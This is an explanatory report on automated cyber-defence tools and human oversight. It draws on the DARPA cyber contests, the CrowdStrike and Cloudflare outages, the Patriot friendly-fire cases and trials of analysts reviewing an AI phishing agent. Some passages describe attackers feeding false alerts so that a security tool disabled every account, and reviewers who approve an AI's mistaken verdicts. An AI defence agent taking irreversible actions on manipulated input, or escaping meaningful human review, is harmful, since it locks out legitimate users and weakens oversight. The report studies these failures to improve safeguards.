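All seven teams published their systems, but outsiders could hardly use them. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, rebuilt that system's main bug-finding parts to run on a single computer and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Although they came from the team that won a contest for systems that work without people, they reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to a maintainer.

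DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to repair important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, has since reported 62 flaws, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36, Woeste writes.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some doubted they needed help, and others wanted it but couldn't get permission. Defence customers are showing interest, though. In September, DARPA chose Theori's system to look for flaws in messaging applications the military uses, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).

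Former members of Team Atlanta helped build MDASH, a flaw-finding system used by Microsoft's security engineers, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). In a pilot with six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). Trail of Bits paired its engineers with maintainers and OpenAI's models, and in the first week they filed 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects, according to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits' running tally for Patch the Planet later reached 2,036 potential bugs, of which 1,357 were confirmed, but maintainers had merged only 466 fixes.

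The gap between bugs and merged fixes suggests that human review has become the bottleneck. Willison (2026) quotes curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who now receives more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. The reports are much better than they used to be, which makes them harder to dismiss, and Stenberg is working longer hours than ever. A maintainer with this workload may start accepting patches without reading them properly, like the analyst who has to approve a containment every five minutes. At the error rates of the contest's two best systems, about one patch in five or six would then introduce a hidden mistake into software that millions of people use.

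### Why the contests could leave people out

DARPA could safely exclude people because of how it set up the contests. Some of the same conditions exist on a live network, at least for some actions.

Neither contest let the machines change software that people were using. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won in 2025, points out that the 2016 machines defended simplified programs on a computer architecture invented for the contest. In 2025 the machines changed copies of real projects, so a bad patch to curl never reached curl's users. A company can likewise try a patch on a copy of its booking system first. But containing an intruder means acting on the real server, because isolating a copy doesn't stop the intruder.

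Teams lost points for mistakes, but they had agreed to that risk. Theori would have come second in 2025 without its penalties for wrong submissions, but it came third and won $1.5 million less. On a hospital network, some of the harm from a wrong action would fall on patients, who have no say in how the tool is set. Hospitals also need far greater accuracy than the contest required. A tool that was wrong half the times it isolated a computer would be useless in a hospital, but a system with the same accuracy in the final lost only 6% of its points.

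The machines could also undo their own patches. Rubeus could remove its patch because the original program was still available and the contest continued either way. On a live network, only some actions can be undone, and undoing them may not reverse all their effects. For example, a shop may permanently lose an order that its website couldn't take during an outage.

The hardest condition to reproduce is the independent referee who judged the results. In 2016 DARPA measured whether each program still worked. In 2025 the organisers knew where they had planted the flaws, and they tested each patch against the attacks that all seven systems had found. Even so, experts had to read the code to find many of the wrong patches. When a security tool disables an employee's account, no referee knows whether the employee was an intruder. Staff may find out only hours later, when somebody reaches the employee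 by phone. Until then, a reviewer's main evidence is the same judgement by the tool that they would want to check.

Attackers on a live network also try to deceive the tool. The 2025 final had no opponents. The closest equivalent was a set of 13 alerts, five of them false, that the organisers sent to test the systems, and Team Atlanta's system accepted two of the false ones. A real intruder can produce as many misleading alerts as needed, as Enriquez did when he got Defender to disable every account on a test network.

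Proposing a patch to a project before its release comes closest to contest conditions, because developers can test the change on a copy and easily reject it. Even then, the former contestants have people check the patches. Cutting off machines during an attack meets far fewer of the contest conditions, although speed matters most there.

### Defence agents trained in simulated networks

Researchers have also built agents that defend whole networks by themselves, mostly inside simulators. They typically learn through reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives information about a simulated network and picks an action, such as isolating a computer, changing a firewall rule or waiting. The simulator then awards or deducts points, for example deducting one point for every infected computer and two for every service the agent has interrupted. Over many thousands of simulated attacks,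 the agent learns which actions tend to score well.

Dotterrer and colleagues report that such agents are good at fast tactical choices but struggle with unfamiliar networks and with decisions that depend on context. The way they learn partly explains this. The simulator can score each action because it tracks which computers are infected, but a real network has no such record. The agent also learns to avoid only the harms that the programmers included. If no simulated employee travels to Singapore, for example, the agent doesn't learn to avoid locking out a real employee who does.

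Real networks also change in ways that a simulator may miss. For example, a simulator built to match Defender's behaviour in Prinos and Brush's first baseline test would have been badly wrong about the repeat two days later. A firm that wanted to use such an agent could first let it recommend actions on the live network, without the power to carry them out, and compare its recommendations with the analysts' decisions.

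## CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages where undoing was not enough

Four large outages between July 2024 and November 2026 began with changes that people made to protect computers or keep their defences up to date. No AI chose a wrong defensive action in any of them. But in at least three, a faulty change spread automatically to a huge number of machines, and people had to undo it under pressure. They would face the same task if a defensive agent made one mistake everywhere at once.

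Rolling back a change on that scale requires both withdrawal, which stops the faulty change from reaching more machines or staying in force, and recovery, which gets the affected machines and services working again. The two can take very different amounts of time.

| Outage | Time until withdrawal | Time until recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 78 minutes | Hours for some computers, over a week for others |
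| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About three hours | Minutes for most traffic, over two hours more for the last services |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 24 minutes | About one minute more |
| National Security Agency, 17 November 2026 | Not public | About three days |

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a customer's computer for attacks and can block them. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe almost everything the computer does. An error there can crash the whole computer, while an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

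CrowdStrike updates its sensor in two ways. New versions of the sensor, which include its AI models, go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike also sends out small configuration files of patterns for the sensor to match, several times a day according to its *Technical Details* (2024). These files are separate from the AI models. In July 2024 they went out without a staged release, and customers could not hold them back.

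At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file meant to detect attackers' misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the resulting crash to a missing value. The template for this kind of detection had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The new file was the first to need the 21st value. The sensor tried to read it from memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows.

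The mismatch had existed since February, and several checks missed it. In the automated tests, the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The validator, a program that checks each file before release, was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template in March but did not run the July file through the part of the sensor that would read it.

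Four earlier files based on the same template had worked, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives those successes as one of the reasons for releasing the July file. The successes were poor evidence that the July file would work, because none of the earlier files used the 21st field.

### Why withdrawal did not restart the computers

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it, so computers that connected later were safe. By then the file had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Fortune (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, took television channels off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops.

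CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file too late to help most of the computers that crashed. The file was already on their disks, and the sensor loads early in startup to catch malware that also loads early. A computer that restarted was therefore likely to read the file and crash again before it could download the corrected version. CrowdStrike could normally send a repair to millions of sensors within minutes, but only if the computers stayed on long enough to receive it.

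Instead, according to GeekWire, somebody had to start each computer in safe mode, which runs Windows without most added software, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this by hand on every computer unless they found a way to automate it. If a firm had 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians, and each repair took 15 minutes, each technician would need 50 hours of uninterrupted work, plus time to reach computers in other buildings.

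Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published repair scripts. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, three days after the crash. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of its pre-update level by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These figures overstate the speed of recovery because they include sensors on computers that never crashed. On 6 August, CrowdStrike's chief executive was still addressing customers whose systems had not recovered.

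Isolating a computer with Defender can create a similar problem if the computer then loses contact with Defender's cloud service. The recovery method has to work even if the tool, the network or the computer is down.

### Staged release and customer control

CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of a list before reading from it. It added tests with real values in every field, and it now tests each new file, not just the first. It also promised to test rollback and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

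The most important change was staged release. CrowdStrike now sends a new file to a small group of computers first, then to larger groups, or "rings". Before each step, it waits and collects data on crashes, slow performance and sudden rises in false positives. If something looks wrong, it can withdraw the file before the next ring receives it.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to one in a hundred of the computers it eventually affected and waited for the results, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Those customers would still have needed technicians. The benefit doesn't depend on how fast people react, as long as the release pauses automatically until they have checked the results.

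Customers can now also choose where and when these files arrive. A hospital might let its office computers receive a new file immediately and its patient-record servers a day later, but the servers would go without the new detection for that day. In July 2024, a delay of an hour or two would have left customers briefly less able to spot one attack technique, which seems minor compared with the outage. The delay would matter more if attackers were already using that technique against the hospital.

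### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. One of its services uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request came from a person or a bot (an automated program). Customers use the resulting score to decide which requests to block. The model needs a file listing the features, or traits of a request, to consider. Because bot operators change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare's software produced a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network.

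At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file then began to return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that handled traffic had reserved memory for at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit. The traffic software could not handle the oversized file, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

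The timeline shows how much of the outage passed before anyone knew what to undo.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors see the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32–13:05 | Engineers investigate a data storage service that depends on the traffic software |
| 13:05 | A bypass for two services reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger and work on restoring an old one |
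| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

Two misleading signs contributed to the delay. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down at the same time. This was a coincidence, but some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both. They suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic.

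A good copy of the feature file existed throughout, but for the first two hours Cloudflare's engineers didn't know they needed it. In the earlier phishing case, analysts at the organization using Defender lost time in the same way when they mistook containment for an attack. A list of recent automatic changes, shown next to the first errors, might have helped in both cases. At Cloudflare, the list would have had to include the 11:05 database change, since the feature file was changing every five minutes anyway.

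Once the engineers knew the cause, they had to stop the software from producing files before inserting the old one by hand and restarting the traffic software. Otherwise, the next automatic run might have replaced the old file with another bad one within five minutes. The analyst in the Singapore example faces the same problem after restoring the account.

### Locked out of the repair

The November outage also affected the tools people needed to respond to it. Customers change their settings through Cloudflare's dashboard, and its login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare service that distinguishes people from bots. Turnstile was down, so most customers who weren't already logged in could not get in. After Cloudflare restored the old file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard again for nearly an hour.

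Cloudflare's own staff had similar trouble. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan, says that in both outages its security systems blocked team members from tools they needed. Some internal systems had also failed because they depended on the broken network. A security company has good reason to restrict access to its tools, but these restrictions delayed the staff responsible for restoring service.

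Some customers may have kept their websites running by routing visitors around Cloudflare. Doing this also removes the protection in front of their servers, so it becomes another change to undo. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for such organisations, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether they planned to reverse them.

An older version of Cloudflare's traffic software didn't crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. The fault was in the software, which never produced proper scores, and not in the model's classifications. But the effect was the same as if a security tool had made a serious mistake, and it was harder to notice than a crash because the websites were still running.

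### A kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks later, Cloudflare's engineers were trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. To do this, they began gradually rolling out a change that let the company's web filter inspect larger requests. They then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the new size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers, so they turned it off.

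Cloudflare used a kill switch, which quickly disables a misbehaving rule, to turn off a testing tool. The command went through a system that reaches every server within seconds. The tool relied on an "execute" rule, which tells the filter to run a second set of rules. According to Cloudflare (2025), nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before.

The switch correctly made the filter skip the rule, but a later piece of code still tried to read the rule's result, which didn't exist, and failed. The bug had been in the code for years. Affected websites, which accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles, returned errors from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. The bug affected only customers who used both the older traffic software and a standard set of Cloudflare's rules.

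Automatic alerts led engineers to declare an incident within three minutes. They reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. The fast channel helped because the servers were still running and could receive the correction. CrowdStrike's channel was also fast, but most of the crashed computers could not receive a correction through it.

The engineers had followed the standard procedure, and the kill switch had worked in earlier incidents. However, using a kill switch also changes a running system. If nobody has tried it on a particular kind of rule, that change is untested, and people may be making it in a hurry. After the November outage, Cloudflare had listed more global kill switches among its planned improvements.

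Systems are still better off with kill switches. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a blog post on software reliability, defends them on the grounds that systems will always do something unexpected eventually, and operators then need as many ways as possible to change a system's behaviour while it runs.

A kill switch is harder to test than other changes, because a switch that takes an hour to reach every server may be useless in an emergency. But no emergency on 5 December required turning off the testing tool everywhere at once, so the engineers could have tried the kill switch on a few servers first. For real emergencies, engineers can test the switch in advance on every type of action it might have to stop. The Army, for example, would have to check that IRON's kill switch can stop an isolation, a traffic block and a patch, including a half-installed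 one.

The engineers were less careful with the change they thought was harmless than with the filter change, which they knew could affect customers. A rule to stage only risky changes would not have helped, because someone has to recognise the risk first.

### Cloudflare's repairs in 2026

After the November outage, Cloudflare promised improvements that it believed would have helped prevent the December one, but it had not finished them by then. On 19 December it published *Code Orange*, which put this work ahead of everything else and aimed to complete most of it by the end of March 2026. The company announced that it had finished in the spring, slightly late.

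Cloudflare says that most of its internal configuration changes now go out in stages, but it does not list the exceptions. A new system called Snapstone bundles a change, releases it gradually, checks for signs of trouble and reverses it automatically if necessary. It can handle a data file like the one in November or a command like the one in December.

The engineers also changed how the software handles an unreadable file. Where possible, it now keeps using the last good version, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, each service either fails open, letting traffic through without the check, or fails closed, blocking it. Failing open makes sense for a bot filter, because a few hours of extra bots usually do less harm than an unreachable website, but it would be dangerous for a login system. An attacker who knows that a filter fails open also has a reason to try to break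 it.

For some services, Cloudflare now runs separate copies for different groups of customers. Changes to Workers, its service for running customers' code, reach free customers first. If a change breaks something, it should affect only a small share of them before the system reverses it. In one week, engineers started more than 50 such releases. This protects paying customers partly by exposing free customers to faults first, which is easier to justify for a free website than it would be for a small clinic using the same security tool as a large hospital.

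To prevent another lockout, the company created backup access to 18 important services. Previously, only a handful of people could use its emergency access, and they had few tools. More than 200 staff practised the new procedures in a drill on 7 April 2026. Backup access also gives intruders another target, so the company has to protect it without making it depend on the systems that might fail.

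Cloudflare also wrote a set of mandatory engineering rules, and AI reviewers check new code against them. One rule forbids the programming shortcut that made the traffic software crash in November. If the AI finds a possible violation, a person has to review the code as well.

All of this comes from Cloudflare's own account. The company says the system would catch the November change if it went out now, while it affected only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, because the faults in both outages appeared immediately and produced many errors, and staged release is good at catching faults like that. The drill is better evidence than a written procedure, but an unplanned outage would test the repairs more severely.

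### Urgent patching at the National Security Agency

NSANet, the internal network that National Security Agency (NSA) staff use for classified information, went down on 17 November 2026. The NSA described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its mission-critical capabilities were fully operational.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that the National Security Agency had been patching flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and that some systems did "not come back up" as expected. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), reports that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws that led to urgent calls for updates. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources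 for the link between the outage and patching.

The disruption to the NSA's classified internal network lasted about three days. The agency closed its headquarters campus to most employees on the first evening and staggered their arrival the next day. According to Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, the network was running again by then, but logins put the greatest strain on it. Cloudflare's dashboard also struggled when thousands of people tried to log in at once. After a restart, recovery can still depend on whether the system can handle everyone who has been waiting to use it.

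*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on Friday 20 November, staff heard a recorded message that the agency was operating under "normal conditions, with exceptions". The government found no evidence of an attack or of a connection with the outages that hit Microsoft, airlines and a large bank that week.

This case supports fewer conclusions than the others because the NSA has not published a technical report. It is unclear whether software or people installed the patches, how many systems failed, and whether staff tried to remove them. Removing a patch would have reopened the flaw, as with IRON's patches, so repairing the system with the patch in place may be the better way to recover.

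### How quickly a protective change should spread

In *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026), Clayton explained the outages in general terms. Many organisations were patching old systems at the same time, and some problems were to be expected when they took those systems down and brought them back up. AI adds to the pressure by finding more flaws to patch.

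Delaying a security patch has also become more dangerous. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use language models to analyse patches, find the flaws they fix, and exploit those flaws. An organisation that releases a patch in stages over a week may therefore give attackers a week to exploit the flaw on machines that are still unpatched. The Army officers who want faster defences could fairly object that staged release brings back some of the delay that automation was supposed to remove.

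A reasonable delay between stages depends on the kind of fault the stages are supposed to reveal. A crash shows up within minutes, so even a half-hour pause would have prevented most of the CrowdStrike outage. A mistaken detection rule may take much longer to notice. If a new rule disables the accounts of employees who sign in from abroad, and the first group to receive it works at head office, the test will show no problem until one of them signs in while travelling abroad.

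Some faults stay hidden through any realistic trial. Microsoft traced its outage of 11 November 2026, which interrupted email and other office services, to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had started to deploy over the summer. The fault appeared only during a later server upgrade. CrowdStrike's mismatch likewise went unnoticed during almost five months of normal use. Staged release limits the damage from faults that appear early, but an organisation still needs a tested way to recover from faults that appear later.

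For the PHP flaws, an organisation could patch a few servers, wait an hour to see whether they restart and accept logins, and patch the rest overnight. If attackers were already breaking in, it might wait only ten minutes or temporarily disconnect the most exposed servers. Either way, it should be able to restore a server that fails after patching, using backups and staff accounts that don't depend on that server.

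## Analysts and missile crews who approved what the machine proposed

During the outages of 2024 to 2026, people could see that something had gone wrong but struggled to undo it. Human control can also fail earlier, when the person who should catch a mistake approves it instead. In one of the best-documented cases, the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew in the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, although the soldiers operating them had the formal power to stop a launch.

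A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the two losses.

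### The Tornado and the F-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, received no answer and fired. They had about one minute to decide and followed the rules for self-defence, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

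The British board of inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending jet could meet those criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. Coalition aircraft also used a second, simpler identification code, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the missile crew had to rely on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace.

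The Patriot crew could have held fire, but most of what they knew came from the machine they were supposed to check. The identification query was a separate check, but it couldn't distinguish a missile from a friendly jet with broken equipment, because neither would answer. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

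After the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby so that there would be another check before any launch. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In early April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that nearby Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

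The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and killed the pilot.

The standby order was a reasonable override, but lifting it also gave permission to fire. A SOC could create the same problem. Suppose an analyst withdraws a tool's permission to isolate computers, and the tool queues the 300 isolations it would have made. If a colleague later restores the permission so that the tool can isolate one infected laptop, it may carry out all 300.

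An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, arguing that there had been enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

### One mistake in a million

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon on technology, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage, so crews had some reason to trust the system.

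During the same 30 days, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The Board estimated that, with some 60 batteries operating, Patriot had millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. If it had two million chances and made one mistake in a million, it would make two mistakes, which is the number of friendly aircraft it shot down. But by Hawley's count Patriot fired at only 11 targets, so even with such a low error rate per chance, those two mistakes made up 18% of its engagements.

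The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic operating method suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. It called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. *Machine Failing*, however, argues that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to prevent many such accidents. Testers had already seen Patriot misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operator training.

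Both explanations fit parts of the record. Better training might have led the crew that fired on the Tornado to wait, and might have helped the officer in the F-18 case remember which mode the batteries were in, but it would not have supplied the missing communications equipment.

Hawley disputes the claim that having someone at the controls amounts to human control. Nobody had clearly defined "positive human control", but officials and developers insisted that Patriot met the requirement for it, even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the control station. Hawley had warned about over-reliance on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later said the paper had predicted everything that happened.

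The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught trainees to question its classifications, but by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Eleven seconds per alert

Security analysts rarely make life-or-death decisions, but like missile crews they have to find a few real threats among many harmless events. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* The center's network monitoring tool raised 115 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, for a security operations center of nine people. If all nine had spent eight hours a day only reading alerts, they would have had about 11 seconds for each alert on the quietest days and two on the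 busiest. They could not read them all, and from 2020 software handled some automatically, for example by blocking the addresses involved.

Only 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly recognises an event but the organisation has a good reason for it. The employee's sign-in from Singapore is an example. It really is unusual, so a more accurate detector would still report it, and somebody has to know about the business trip. Yang and colleagues also cite interviews with 18 SOC workers who complained about the number of alerts but, surprisingly, did not worry about false positives. Later interviews suggest this is because staff attribute most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers.

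Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period also could not be found from network alerts. In another, the intruder got in through a badly configured database and downloaded files two minutes later. Nearly all of the roughly 1,100 related alerts concerned what the hijacked server did to other machines afterwards. An analyst who only approves or rejects what the tool raises cannot catch an attack that it never reports. The centre runs an unusually open research network, and the researchers had no alerts from individual computers, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

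*Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on analysts, reports that intrusion detection systems often have false-alarm rates above 95%. It cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are frequent.

Some of this workload is avoidable. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules create much more work if they don't limit repeated alerts or distinguish successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. The researchers showed that a SOC could reduce the workload without losing coverage by designing its rules better. A firm that gets 3,000 alerts a day should check how many it needs before deciding whether people or software should handle them.

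### What analysts miss when they see the machine's verdict

The most direct evidence on security analysts comes from Microsoft, which sells the tool it tested. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial in which 167 professional analysts each judged whether 25 emails were malicious or harmless. The emails were real ones that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

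Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. A control group of 52 worked without AI. An "aware" group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. Emails the agent considered malicious came first in their list. A "blind" group of 59 got the emails in that order but didn't know that an AI had sorted them. The analysts earned more for speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

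The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. Each queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious, each with a plausible explanation. The aware group knew from the instructions that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| What the analyst faced | Aware group | Control group |
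|---|---|---|
| Malicious email the agent called harmless: analyst missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email the agent called malicious: analyst wrongly flagged it | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless email the agent judged correctly: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious email the agent judged correctly: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |

When the agent wrongly called malicious emails safe, the share that analysts missed nearly tripled. Its correct verdicts helped analysts, who wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary harmless emails without them. The other two differences were not statistically significant.

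Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and they did spend 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group. But each analyst saw only one harmless email falsely labeled "malicious", so the estimate of the agent's effect on errors there is imprecise. A simple calculation from the group sizes gives a range from 13 percentage points fewer errors to 25 more. Analysts also accepted more than half of these false labels. If a tool had proposed disabling the sender's account each time, the analysts would have stopped fewer than half of the mistakes.

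Some of the extra misses in the larger effect may also come from the order of the emails. The aware group saw the falsely labelled malicious email among 19 harmless ones in the later part of the queue, while the control group saw its emails in random order. The blind group could help show how much the order mattered, but the main results on these errors compare only the aware and control groups.

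### Two checks that fail together

A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability. Let b be the chance that a machine makes an error in a given case, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. The average share of cases in which an error gets past both is then

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average over all cases. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the machine and the reviewer tend to fail in the same cases. People often assume that it is zero and multiply the two error rates. But a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict first may adopt its mistakes, which raises the covariance.

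Bono's trial simulated an agent that misses 20% of malicious emails, or 200 out of every 1,000. If analysts judged those 200 without seeing the agent's verdict, they would miss 17%, or 34 emails. If they saw the verdict first, they would miss 46%, or 92. If nobody checked the emails, all 200 would get through.

Microsoft's product takes the last option by closing the emails that the agent judges harmless. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent, so checking adds little. Closing these emails saves a lot of work, because most reported emails are harmless. But analysts caught 108 of the 200 even after seeing the false verdict, so checking has a substantial benefit. The agent's perfect score on the original emails doesn't show that checking is unnecessary, since only 11 of them were malicious. An agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails would still catch all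 11 about one time in twelve.

Hiding the agent's verdict until the analyst has decided would keep the analyst's review more independent as a second check, but it would also bring back the false alarms that the agent's correct verdicts prevent. A SOC might therefore hide the verdict only for decisions where a mistake would be serious, such as whether to reopen a finance director's account after a suspected theft.

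### What automation bias does and doesn't explain

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review is the usual source for explaining such mistakes. It connected automation bias with complacency, in which people stop closely monitoring a reliable machine. According to Ghanem's summary, both problems affect experts as well as novices, and training and instructions do little to prevent them. People become less vigilant when a machine is consistently right and more vigilant again when its reliability varies.

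*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the missile crew that shot down the Tornado did. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag.

The Microsoft trial supports the 2010 account of omission errors. The analysts were professionals, had money at stake and knew the agent's error rates, but false reassurance still misled them. The trial found no clear increase in commission errors, perhaps because a "malicious" verdict made analysts look harder. The effect may therefore depend on whether the machine's advice draws attention to a case or away from it. More experience did not seem to protect the analysts. Those with less than a year in the job caught 8 to 9 percentage points more malicious emails. Bono suggests this is probably because junior staff do more of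 this work every day.

Newer work also disputes the idea that instructions and design can do little to reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was much easier than solving the problem alone. A written reason such as "this sign-in is unusual for this employee" sounds convincing but takes work to verify, while a link to the employee's travel booking lets the analyst check in seconds.

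In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four styles of presenting AI advice. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background each classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, and every participant tried all four styles.

| How the AI explained its advice | Correct decisions | Decisions changed after reading |
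|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 65% | 12% |
| Short written reason | 71% | 18% |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 19% |
| Confidence score, with a written reason on request | 82% | 23% |

Novices tended to trust the written reasons too much. When shown only the confidence score, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely inspected the details. This suggests that showing only a score such as "0.93" encourages quick approval. But each participant judged only four alerts per explanation style. Nobody worked without AI, so the study can compare explanations but can't show whether the advice itself caused errors. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting guidelines preliminary.

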